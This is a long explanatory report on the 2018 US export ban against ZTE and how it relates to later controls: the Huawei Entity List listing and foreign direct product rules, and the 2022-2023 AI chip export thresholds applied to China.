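# The 2018 ZTE export ban as a precedent for US chip export controls on China

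## The 2018 export ban on ZTE and how it stopped the company

On April 15, 2018, the US Department of Commerce barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and smartphones, from buying American parts, software and technology for seven years. On May 9 ZTE told investors that its main operations had stopped. President Donald Trump then intervened, ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and replace its leadership, and the department lifted the ban on July 13, after 89 days. The episode showed how heavily one of China's biggest technology companies relied on American suppliers. The United States later used the same export regulations to restrict sales to Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, and, from October 2022, sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole.

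ZTE (Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation) is based in Shenzhen, and its shares trade there and in Hong Kong. In 2017, when ZTE first settled the case, the law firm Baker McKenzie ranked it as China's second-largest producer of telecommunications equipment. ZTE sells radios, routers and optical gear to phone companies for their networks, and handsets to the public.

### Licences, lists and denial orders

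The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on commercial technology and on many military items. According to *U.S. Export Controls Restrictions Imposed on Chinese Telecommunications Giant ZTE* (2016), a client note by the law firm Akin Gump, an item is subject to US export rules if it is in the United States or passing through, or if it is of American origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made product is also covered if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 percent by value, or if it is the direct product of certain American technology. A distributor in Singapore that resells a California chip therefore has to follow BIS rules.

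Sellers can ship many covered items to most customers without a licence, but other shipments need one, which is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The Entity List widens this requirement for the foreign parties it names. Anyone sending them covered items must first get a licence, and BIS can announce in advance that it will refuse applications by default.

ZTE has faced both an Entity List listing and a denial order, which is harsher. BIS imposes a denial order as a penalty for breaking the rules, and it bars the named party from all dealings in items subject to US export rules. Suppliers to a company on the Entity List might still get licences, but a company under a denial order may not apply for a licence or use one. Nobody else may supply it with covered goods, finance their purchase or repair those it already owns.

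### Iran and the 2017 settlement

ZTE's trouble began with two contracts it signed in late 2010 to build and equip phone networks in Iran. A new mobile operator, later called Rightel, placed a first order of about $165 million, and the Telecommunications Company of Iran signed for $130.2 million. A US embargo forbade sending American goods to either customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd* and the accompanying charging letter list routers, microprocessors, servers and databases among the American items in the deals, "without which the ZTE equipment could not function" as the contracts required.

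ZTE first tried to buy the goods through a front company, Beijing 8 Star. Suppliers were reluctant to deal with a firm that had no credit history, so ZTE used a subsidiary to buy them instead. It mostly shipped the goods itself, packing American boxes between foreign ones. Internal documents used "YL" as a code for Iran. A news report and a US subpoena in 2012 led ZTE to stop the shipments, but it resumed them in 2014 through another Chinese company. Meanwhile its lawyers, whom it had misled, assured American investigators that the shipments had ended. In early 2016 a team of 13 employees deleted the evidence from company databases before outside accountants could find it.

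ZTE's managers knew what they were risking. In 2011 the legal department wrote a report, which the chief executive signed, noting that ZTE had "many technologies and components that came from suppliers in the U.S." The department warned that the United States could blacklist ZTE and ban it from buying American products.

BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. It also published what appeared to be ZTE's own secret memos, a step Akin Gump noted was unusual. The listing would have cut ZTE off from American parts, but later that month BIS issued a temporary licence that let suppliers keep shipping, and it renewed the licence until the case settled a year later. Because shipments continued, the 2016 listing did not reveal what ZTE would do without those parts.

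In the settlement of March 2017, ZTE admitted 380 violations: one count of conspiracy over Iran, 283 over shipments of equipment to North Korea, and 96 of evasion for lying and destroying records. The penalties came to $1.19 billion, a record for such a case. BIS imposed $661 million, the criminal fine and forfeiture came to about $430 million, and the Treasury Department imposed about $101 million. BIS suspended $300 million of its penalty, leaving ZTE $892 million to pay. The plea deal also put ZTE on three years of corporate probation under an independent monitor, according to ICE, the US immigration and customs agency.

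BIS also suspended a seven-year denial order, which it could activate if ZTE broke the export rules again or failed to meet the terms of the settlement.

### Why BIS activated the ban

ZTE broke those terms by misreporting how it had disciplined its staff. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, its lawyers had told the US government that the company had punished, or soon would punish, 39 employees and officials for their part in the violations. On February 2, 2018, BIS asked for the details, including pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the letters of reprimand it had described. It sent them about a month after BIS asked. All but one of the employees concerned had also received their 2016 bonuses, which ZTE had said it would cut by 30 to 50 percent for some of them.

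On March 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notified ZTE that it intended to activate the ban. ZTE replied three days later with a plea for leniency, which BIS quoted in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. ZTE asked why it would risk a $300 million fine and a place on the denied parties list, "which would effectively destroy the Company", just to avoid sending some letters and reducing some bonuses. It argued that no sane company would take that risk on purpose, so BIS should wait for an internal investigation to explain what had gone wrong.

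Richard Majauskas, the Commerce official who signed the order, was not persuaded. He wrote that ZTE had been taking irrational risks for years and that no investigation could make its false statements true. He also considered only collecting the suspended $300 million, but reasoned that this was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when $892 million had not. He activated the ban in full, until March 13, 2025.

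The grounds for the ban were narrow. Majauskas wrote about lying to investigators and whether ZTE could be a trustworthy recipient of American goods, not about China's technological rise or chips as a strategic asset. The Commerce Department called the penalty "a regulatory action" unrelated to its trade disputes with China. Minyuan Zhao, a management professor at the Wharton School, told the school's business journal, Knowledge at Wharton, that some Chinese people did not believe the department's claim.

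### How the cutoff worked

The order took effect on the day Majauskas signed it. It barred everyone, American or foreign, from sending ZTE any item subject to US export rules and from servicing any such item in ZTE's possession. BIS defined servicing as installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying or testing. ZTE itself could not buy, use, sell, store or transport covered items that had come from the United States. Read literally, the order barred ZTE from using even the American parts already in its warehouses.

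ZTE used American parts in everything it made. Its phones had Qualcomm processors and ran on Google's Android operating system. It bought radio chips from Qorvo and Skyworks, and parts for its optical networks from the photonics makers NeoPhotonics and Oclaro. ZTE asked the Shenzhen exchange to suspend trading in its shares from April 17. On May 9, 24 days after the order, it announced that its major operating activities had ceased.

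Replacing a chip takes much longer than that. A phone maker that loses its processor has to find another one, redesign the circuit board around it, adapt the software and test the result. Zhao said that because so many separate parts are involved, rebuilding such a supply chain inside China would take a long time, and the product might be worse. In discussing Huawei, she also said that many components in network gear are so specialised that the market for them is too small to recover the cost of developing a substitute. Buying from a third country might not have helped either, because the ban also covered foreign chips with enough controlled American content.

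How American was ZTE's equipment? The published estimates vary a good deal:

- Bloomberg, which Akin Gump cited in 2016, put American suppliers' share at 43 percent of the inputs for the handsets and network equipment that ZTE made in China. That was more than $450 million of goods a quarter.
- Knowledge at Wharton reported in 2018 that ZTE bought more than a quarter of its components from US companies, and 70 percent of its smartphone chips from Qualcomm.
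- The technology journalist Cooke, in *ZTE denial and the semiconductor supply chain*, put Qualcomm processors in about half of ZTE's phones.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they count different things (inputs to goods made in China, components across the company, chips, phones) and come from different years. From any of them, one might expect a company that lost a quarter of its inputs, or even 43 percent, to shrink by roughly that much rather than shut down.

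A shortage of one part can stop production however little the part costs, because a device needs all of its parts. Suppose a phone takes one unit each of *n* different components, and ZTE has *x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ of them in stock. The number of phones it can build is the smallest of those numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂, … *x*ₙ). If the stock of one radio chip falls to zero, so does output, whether the chip accounts for 20 percent of the phone's cost or 0.2 percent. ZTE can keep building the phone only if a supplier outside the ban makes a substitute and ZTE can switch to it before its usable stock runs out. Evidently, too many of ZTE's products had parts it could not replace in time.

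The share by value measures what American sellers stand to lose. At Bloomberg's 2016 rate, a ban lasting almost exactly one quarter would have held up about $450 million of sales, though ZTE presumably made some of those purchases later. The losses were spread over many suppliers, so the damage to each was modest. According to Cooke, Qorvo earned about $10 million a quarter from sales involving ZTE. Skyworks expected to lose $25 million to $30 million a year, under 1 percent of its revenue at the time. NeoPhotonics had counted on ZTE and its suppliers for up to 5 percent of its revenue, and it wrote down about $1.2 million of inventory held for ZTE.

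ZTE had a net loss of about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) in 2018, after making a profit the year before. Much of the loss was the fine it paid to end the ban, so the annual figure understates the danger the company was in that May, when it had no date for restarting operations. Richard Dasher, who studies Asian technology at Stanford, said during the ban that "the company that's really in danger is ZTE itself."

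### Trump's reversal

On May 13, four days after ZTE announced the shutdown, Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". He said too many jobs in China had been lost and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to get it done. He later said Xi had asked him to look into the case. In a second message on May 14, he gave two more reasons for helping ZTE: it bought many of its parts from American companies, and the matter was part of "the larger trade deal" he was negotiating with China.

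That undercut the Commerce Department's account of the ban as pure law enforcement. The decision to impose it may well have been law enforcement, since ZTE admitted to a long record of false statements, but the decision to lift it was openly political. China also had something to offer in return, because its commerce ministry was then holding up Qualcomm's purchase of the chipmaker NXP. Cooke thought this might be part of the background.

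Many in Congress were appalled, including Republicans such as Senator Marco Rubio. On May 17 the House Appropriations Committee voted unanimously to bar the Commerce Department from spending money to undo the April order. In June the Senate passed its annual defence bill, 85 to 10, with a clause that would have restored the ban. Negotiators for the two chambers removed the clause in July, and the final law only limited federal purchases of ZTE and Huawei equipment.

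ZTE and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed a *Superseding Settlement Agreement* on June 7, 2018, which raised the BIS penalty to $1.761 billion. ZTE had paid $361 million of that in 2017. It now had to pay $1 billion within 60 days and place the remaining $400 million in escrow at an American bank for ten years, which it would forfeit if it broke the terms.

The other conditions gave a US agency unusual power over how a foreign company was run. ZTE had 30 days to replace its entire board and dismiss everyone at the level of senior vice president or above. It had to hire and pay for a compliance coordinator chosen by BIS, with a staff of at least six and full access to records and personnel related to compliance. For ten years, the coordinator would report equally to BIS and to ZTE's leadership. ZTE also had to tell BIS how much of the company the Chinese government owned, and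 to publish the US export classification of every covered item it sold.

After ZTE paid, Majauskas ended the ban on July 13 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018). In *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche*, the U.S. Department of Commerce claimed that the settlement set a new precedent for monitoring a company's compliance with the law. It did not mention using the supply of chips against China more widely.

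### The suspended order and the bribery investigation

After the ban ended, ZTE still faced the threat of another. The June settlement contains a new denial order, which BIS suspended for a ten-year probationary period, until June 2028. If ZTE breaks the terms before then, BIS can activate a ban that runs for ten years from the date it finds the breach. ZTE waived any right to an administrative appeal of such a decision.

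That clause began to matter again in December 2025, when Freifeld and Lynch's *Exclusive-China's ZTE may pay over $1 billion to the US* (Reuters) reported that the Justice Department was pressing ahead with an investigation of ZTE for allegedly bribing foreign officials to win contracts in South America and elsewhere. The article's two unnamed sources expected ZTE to pay more than $1 billion to resolve the investigation, and one thought the sum could reach $2 billion or more. A deal would need the Chinese government's approval. ZTE confirmed it was in contact with the department, and its Hong Kong shares fell more than 12 percent.

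The investigation had outlasted a pause in enforcement of the foreign bribery law. Trump halted enforcement in early 2025, and prosecutors resumed it in the second half of the year, according to *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026), a review by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

Bribery is not in itself an export violation, but one of Freifeld and Lynch's sources said the Commerce Department was reviewing the same facts to see whether ZTE had violated the 2018 settlement. The most likely basis for a violation may be the older criminal case, because the settlement requires ZTE to comply with its 2017 plea agreement and sentence, which included probation. The investigators date the most recent suspected act to 2018. The month could matter a lot, since the settlement's ten-year probationary period began only that June.

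A second ban would still hurt ZTE. The company uses Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips in its high-end phones and buys from Intel, AMD and other American firms for its phones, servers and networking gear. Servers matter far more to it than they did in 2018. Computing products brought in 35.1 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to an earnings release from ZTE (2026).

ZTE listed the suspended order among its contingent risks in its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026), dated August 21, and said it was complying with export control laws. It also said it was still communicating with the Justice Department about the bribery investigation and that there had been "no material progress". No settlement, charge or renewed ban had been reported by early December 2026.

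## From ZTE to Huawei: the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule

Ten months after it lifted the ban on ZTE, the Commerce Department restricted American sales to Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. On May 16, 2019, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, as it had done to ZTE in 2016, instead of using a denial order. Huawei kept producing. A year later, BIS issued a rule that extended its controls to chips made in other countries and hurt Huawei far more than the listing had.

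### A judgement about risk

Unlike ZTE's denial order, which punished violations the company had admitted, an Entity List entry requires no admission or conviction. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides on each addition by majority vote. The members need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing a company requires a unanimous vote.

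The allegations that officials cited against Huawei resembled the ZTE case but had not been proved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the notice of the listing, relies mainly on a 13-count indictment in New York. Prosecutors accused Huawei of supplying Iran with American goods, technology and banking services without a licence, and of deceiving the officials who enforce sanctions.

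Suppliers now needed a licence to send Huawei even non-sensitive American goods, according to the law firm Covington's client note *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019). As with ZTE in 2016, BIS would presume that it should refuse applications. Christopher Ford, whose bureau at the State Department had nominated Huawei for the list, stressed that BIS could still grant licences. He explained in *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (2020) that most American exports to the company had not needed a licence before, so the listing let officials see for the first time what Huawei was buying.

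### What observers expected in 2019

Commentators disagreed about how closely Huawei's listing would resemble the ban that had recently cut ZTE off from American parts. Samm Sacks, who studied China's digital economy at New America, called the listing "essentially a death knell" in the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's new chokehold on Huawei threatens the telecom firm*. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute told the same newspaper that the administration had consciously avoided a flat ban like ZTE's, which suggested that it did not want to destroy Huawei. Jim Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies also expected Commerce to license some sales, and told Asia Times that he did not foresee a "ZTE near-death-like experience".

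In Caixin Global's *Geopolitics of ZTE Case Offer Clues to Likely Outcome for Huawei-Washington Clash*, the columnist Doug Young called a Huawei settlement with a record fine "almost certain", though it might take a month or two longer than ZTE's. Young knew that Huawei had better technology than ZTE, but thought politics would matter more, since phone companies in Britain and France would suffer if Huawei collapsed. Huawei reached no such deal, and a year later the United States tightened the restrictions.

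The differences between the companies mattered more than Young expected. In *Huawei*, a 2019 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, Fan pointed out that ZTE sold 47 percent of its phones in the United States in 2017 and only 17 percent in China. Huawei had never been among the ten biggest phone brands in America, and it designed its own phone processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon, whereas ZTE relied on Qualcomm. ZTE therefore had strong reasons to settle quickly, while Huawei could hold out longer.

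### Why the listing did little at first

In an extract from his book *Chokepoints* (2025) that The Wire China published, Edward Fishman, a former State Department and Treasury official, writes that the listing "hardly made a dent in Huawei's business". One reason was that Huawei had stockpiled components. Fan estimated that it had about three months' worth, which helped at first but would not have lasted a year.

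On May 20, 2019, four days after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also eased the restrictions by issuing a 90-day temporary general licence, which it repeatedly extended until August 2020. The licence covered less than the temporary one that had kept ZTE supplied in 2016. It allowed suppliers to help run existing Huawei networks, support phones already in use and fix security flaws. It protected Huawei's customers, including rural American phone companies, more than Huawei's production of new equipment.

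The biggest gap was the de minimis rule, the usual 25 percent threshold for controlled American content in foreign-made goods. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip that sells for $20 and contains $2 of controlled American parts. The American share is 10 percent, so the factory can sell the chip to Huawei without BIS's permission. The de minimis rule would bring the chip under US control only if those parts were worth more than $5.

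The factory may also use American machines to make the chip, but their value does not count towards the 25 percent because no part of the machines ends up in the chip. The factory could depend completely on those machines and still sell the chip to Huawei without a licence, while an American company making an equivalent chip in Texas would need one.

The listing thus penalised companies for manufacturing in the United States. According to Fishman, chipmakers with American factories lost business from Huawei, while competitors that had moved production abroad did well. Suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could fill the orders that American firms had to turn down.

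### How the foreign direct product rule works

BIS closed the gap with a foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with US technology or equipment, however little American content they contain. Fishman traces the original rule to 1959, when it covered missile components and other sensitive items that foreign factories made with US technology.

Each version of the rule asks what is made, what it is made with and who receives it. Before 2020 the answers confined it to a small class of goods. As *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley, explains, both the American technology and the finished foreign product had to be under US control for national security reasons. Ordinary phone chips did not qualify. BIS changed the tests for Huawei twice in 2020, in May and again in August:

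| Version | What is made | What it is made with | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | Sensitive goods, mostly those under national security controls | US technology or software under similar controls | Buyers in specified countries |
| May 2020 | Chip designs by Huawei, and chips made from its designs | Specified US technology or software, or factory equipment derived from it | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
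| August 2020 | Goods of any design | Largely the same technology, software and equipment | Huawei as a party to the deal, or anyone supplying parts for goods that Huawei makes, buys or orders |

If HiSilicon designed the $20 chip and the Taiwanese factory made it with American equipment, the May rule required a licence once the factory knew that the chip was going to Huawei, even though the American content was still 10 percent. If a Taiwanese company had designed the chip for sale to any phone maker, Huawei could still buy it without a licence under the May rule. The August rule covered that sale too.

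The May rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set a broad test for equipment. It counted any equipment essential to making a chip to Huawei's specifications, including machines used only to test the chip. BIS later clarified that equipment of the specified types counted as essential if a factory used it at any stage of production, so one such machine could bring a whole production line's sales to Huawei under American control.

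Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said in his department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* that Huawei had responded to the listing with an "indigenization effort" that was still "dependent on U.S. technologies". He was describing HiSilicon, which designed chips with American software and had them made in factories that used American tools. Designing its own chips had protected Huawei from the 2019 listing, and the May rule targeted that defence.

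Comments on the May rule alerted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to a remaining gap for chips designed by companies other than Huawei. BIS complained in its August rule, *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), of an "uneven playing field" for sellers whose comparable goods already fell under US rules. An industry association asked BIS to exempt kinds of chip that had been on the market since 2011 or earlier. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction, but it agreed to consider licences case by case for goods that could support only 4G and earlier networks. The Commerce Department (2020) said the August rule would restrict Huawei's access to foreign chips "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips."

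### TSMC, Huawei and Britain

The rule's success depended largely on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured HiSilicon's most advanced chips. TSMC chose to stop supplying Huawei so that it could keep buying American tools. It took no new Huawei orders after May 15, 2020, and planned no shipments after September 14, when the grace period for chips already in production ended, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). TSMC's annual report confirms that it stopped shipping to Huawei on September 15.

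Huawei used the grace period well. Fishman ranks it as TSMC's second-biggest customer. TSMC's accounts do not name the customer in second place, but its purchases rose from about NT$153 billion in 2019 to NT$167 billion in 2020, and its share of revenue slipped only from 14 percent to 12 percent. If that customer was Huawei in both years, Huawei bought more in eight and a half months of 2020 than in all of 2019. That would fit the speculation, reported in AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September*, that Huawei had placed very large orders to get ahead of the ban.

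TSMC could afford to comply with the new rules. In TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, forecast that revenue would grow more than 20 percent in dollars that year, even after accounting for them. When an analyst asked whether TSMC could fill the capacity Huawei would leave, even on its newest production lines, Wei said it could. The choice to comply might have been much harder if TSMC's factories had been half empty.

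Huawei was the world's second-largest phone maker when the supply ended, ahead of Apple. Its total revenue then fell from about 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion yuan in 2021, and revenue at its consumer business, which sells the phones, dropped by about half. Some of that decline came from losing its budget phone brand, Honor, which it sold in November 2020 because of the supply restrictions. Unlike ZTE, Huawei never announced that its main operations had stopped, and it later returned to making advanced phones, using chips made in China.

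The rule also led Britain to reverse its policy on Huawei. Prime Minister Theresa May had agreed in April 2019 to let the company supply parts of the country's 5G network, and in January 2020 her successor, Boris Johnson, refused a personal request from Trump to overturn that decision. According to Fishman, the government began an emergency review within days of the May rule, because without high-end chips nobody could be sure how well Huawei's equipment would work or whether the company could maintain it. In July, Johnson ordered phone companies to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had by 2027, at a cost of about £2 billion. China's new security law for Hong Kong, imposed on June 30, had also hardened opinion in London, so the chip rule may not have been enough on its own.

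### Seagate's hard drives

Seagate, a hard drive maker, was the first American company that BIS punished heavily for selling to Huawei. In September 2020, Seagate announced that it would continue those sales. The only two other makers of such drives had stopped, so Seagate became Huawei's sole source. Between August 2020 and September 2021, it sent Huawei more than 7.4 million foreign-made drives worth about $1.1 billion and extended Huawei over $1 billion in credit.

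In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated was more than twice its profit on the drives it sold to Huawei. According to *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), the rule applied if a foreign plant, or a major component of one, was the direct product of certain US technology. The case therefore did not depend on whether the drives contained American parts. John Sonderman, then BIS's director of export enforcement, warned companies selling to Huawei to check their "entire manufacturing process" for tools that were direct products of such technology.

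The settlement also included a five-year suspended denial order, the same kind of threat BIS had used against ZTE in 2017. A denial order would seriously endanger an American manufacturer, which could hardly operate without items subject to US export rules.

### The legal dispute

The legal objection to the rule arises because it covers ordinary goods, such as the Seagate drives, that most customers could buy freely. Under international law, a country mainly regulates conduct on its own territory, conduct with substantial effects there and the conduct of its own nationals. The Huawei rule can forbid a Taiwanese company from selling a Taiwanese product to a Chinese company. International law lets states act against foreign conduct that threatens their security, and trade agreements contain similar exceptions. Critics accept that these exceptions cover missile parts, but doubt that they cover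 every product made with American-derived machinery.

The US government responds that Huawei itself is the danger, whatever the product. BIS justified both 2020 rules on national security and foreign policy grounds. Ford wrote that Huawei sold communications technology to several branches of the Chinese military and to the Ministry of State Security. Fishman reports that the FBI had also told the White House that Huawei equipment on cell towers near military sites in the Midwest could disrupt communications about nuclear weapons. If these concerns are well founded, denying the company all useful goods makes sense.

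International tribunals largely let governments define their own essential security interests. A World Trade Organization panel did so when it ruled on Ukraine's challenge to Russian transit restrictions, though it required states to define those interests in good faith. Critics can point to BIS's complaint about an uneven playing field, which sounds like a commercial motive. But the complaint can also be read as a security concern, since a ban on American chips achieves little if Huawei can buy equivalent chips elsewhere.

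Critics also argue that the rule exceeds what American law allows. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and calls for limits on controls that the United States imposes alone. But when Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, challenged its place on the Entity List, a federal appeals court read the Commerce Department's powers broadly. A foreign government would also struggle to win at the World Trade Organization, because the United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body and an appeal by the losing party can leave a dispute unresolved. The objection is probably weakest for Huawei, because it is a single company and the government has set out a detailed security case against it. The objection gets stronger as BIS applies similar rules to more companies.

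### Did ZTE serve as the model?

The official explanations do not present ZTE as a precedent. BIS did not mention ZTE in its reasons for the 2019 listing or the May 2020 rule. In the August 2020 notice, it mentioned ZTE when describing another agency's limits on buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE. These omissions prove little, because legal notices set out legal grounds. But Ford's paper was a long strategic defence of the policy, and he too began with Huawei, starting from its indictment in January 2019. As a parallel, he used China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company whose 2016 indictment helped lead the United States to tighten its rules on nuclear exports to China.

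Fishman sees the financial sanctions on Iran as the model for the 2020 rule on Huawei, and his extract does not mention ZTE. Starting in 2006, the Treasury official Stuart Levey persuaded foreign banks to drop Iranian business by warning them of the legal risks of handling it. The Obama administration went further and made foreign companies choose between doing business with Iran and doing business with the United States. Fishman argues that the 2020 rule gave chipmakers much the same choice about Huawei.

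He also says American chipmakers played a part. Their lobbyists, "eager to level the playing field with foreign competitors", discussed tougher measures with Commerce officials before the department revived the 1959 rule. BIS used almost the same phrase in August 2020, which supports his account.

A denial order like ZTE's covers only items subject to US export rules, so it too would not have covered the $20 Taiwanese chip, and it would not have stopped TSMC from making most of HiSilicon's chips. To stop TSMC, BIS had to extend those rules to more items, which it had not needed to do against ZTE.

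ZTE's collapse did not convince Washington that it could stop Huawei. Ivan Kanapathy, who worked on Asia policy at the National Security Council, told Fishman that others in the government, including the intelligence agencies, called the effort "a lost cause". His superior, Matt Pottinger, later said that officials had "psyched ourselves out" over the dangers of confronting China. They had reason to worry about questions the ZTE case had left open, such as whether TSMC would comply and how China would retaliate if Trump did not call off the campaign.

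The ZTE ban may still have influenced the officials who chose the 2019 listing. They had seen it halt the company within weeks and then watched Trump reverse it, and Scissors's reading implies that they picked a milder tool as a result. But that is an inference from their choice, and none of them is on record here giving that reason. The ban's influence on Huawei is easier to establish. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2019 that Huawei had been stockpiling components and racing to develop its own supplies in case of a similar ban, which helps explain why the listing did so little.

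## From listed companies to AI chips: the rules since October 2022

BIS had aimed its 2020 rules at Huawei alone, but the rule it issued on October 7, 2022 covered all of China. Sellers now needed a licence to send anyone in China a chip above a set performance level, even if the buyer had broken no law and was not on the Entity List. BIS would refuse most applications by default.

The change began in late August 2022, when, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, BIS told the American AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to ship certain chips to China.

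### Chips, factories and people

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covers the kind of fast chips that companies use to train AI models, and computers that contain them. Nvidia designs such chips in the United States, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so BIS reused the foreign direct product rule. The version it had written for Huawei put foreign-made chips under US control based on who was buying them, while the new version does so based on the chips' performance and whether they are going to China.

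BIS wrote another version of the rule for goods going into Chinese supercomputers. It also extended the rule to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. ZTE was not one of the 28. BIS explained that factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts based on American technology, so "more conventional export control measures" would not work.

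Cutting off finished chips would achieve little if China could make its own, so the rule also restricted chipmaking equipment. Some advanced tools now needed a licence for any Chinese customer. For factories making advanced chips, the restriction covered every item subject to US export rules, down to an ordinary valve or spare part. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the kinds of production that count:

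- processors and other logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors, at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch (a measure of how closely its circuits are packed) of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with at least 128 layers.

BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case.

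The third part of the rule required US persons, a term that includes American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before helping to develop or make advanced chips in China. An American engineer now needed a licence to service a Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory, even if US export rules did not cover the machine. Earlier limits on such work generally applied only when the person knew that it contributed to a forbidden use, such as missiles. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made this hard to know, so it required a licence even when the final use was unclear.

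All three parts took effect within two weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later, explains that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Huawei had benefited from a shorter grace period in 2020.

### The government's reasons

In the 2022 rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous weapons systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. Majauskas had justified the ZTE ban by citing the company's false statements, but BIS was now trying to limit what China could do, regardless of whether its companies had been honest.

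The precedents it cited were about supercomputers. The oldest was the 2015 listing of China's National University of Defense Technology, three years before the ZTE ban. The university had used American processors in machines that BIS believed were helping nuclear weapons work.

National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had described a broader aim in September 2022, saying that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. BIS repeated the phrase in its briefing on the rule, according to Arnold & Porter (2022). A lead in AI chips matters commercially as well as militarily, and a performance threshold cannot separate commercial uses from military ones, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. Controlling sales to the whole country follows fairly naturally if one accepts BIS's view that the Chinese government can readily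 turn civilian technology to military use, but the rule looks much too broad if one does not.

### Calculating the thresholds

US rules measure a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. If the chip works with numbers of several lengths, the rules use the highest result.

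Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if its total processing performance was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-rate threshold matters because training a large AI model means dividing the work among many chips, which must constantly share their results.

Nvidia rates its A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its total processing performance is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so the rule covered it. Nvidia then produced the A800 for Chinese customers. The A800 calculates just as fast, but its links run at only 400 gigabytes per second, which is below the rule's threshold, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

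CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that this was legal. But BIS concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the link speed test. Any data centre chip scoring 4,800 or more, including the A800, now needed a licence for China.

BIS also had to consider buyers who might make up for slower chips by using more of them. CSET thinks that officials probably wanted to lower the limit to 1,600, but that this alone would have caught discontinued data centre chips and consumer gaming chips. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Newer designs usually fit more computing into each square millimetre. The limits for data centre chips became:

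| Treatment for China | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice to BIS | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice to BIS | 1,600 or more, if under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The government has 25 days after receiving a notice to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. Gaming chips face only the notice requirement, and only if they score at least 4,800.

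Nvidia designed around these limits too. Its H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. The chip's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice. The H200, which Nvidia sells worldwide, performs about 989 trillion such operations per second and scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the licence threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score.

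| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Licence under 2022 thresholds? | Licence under 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

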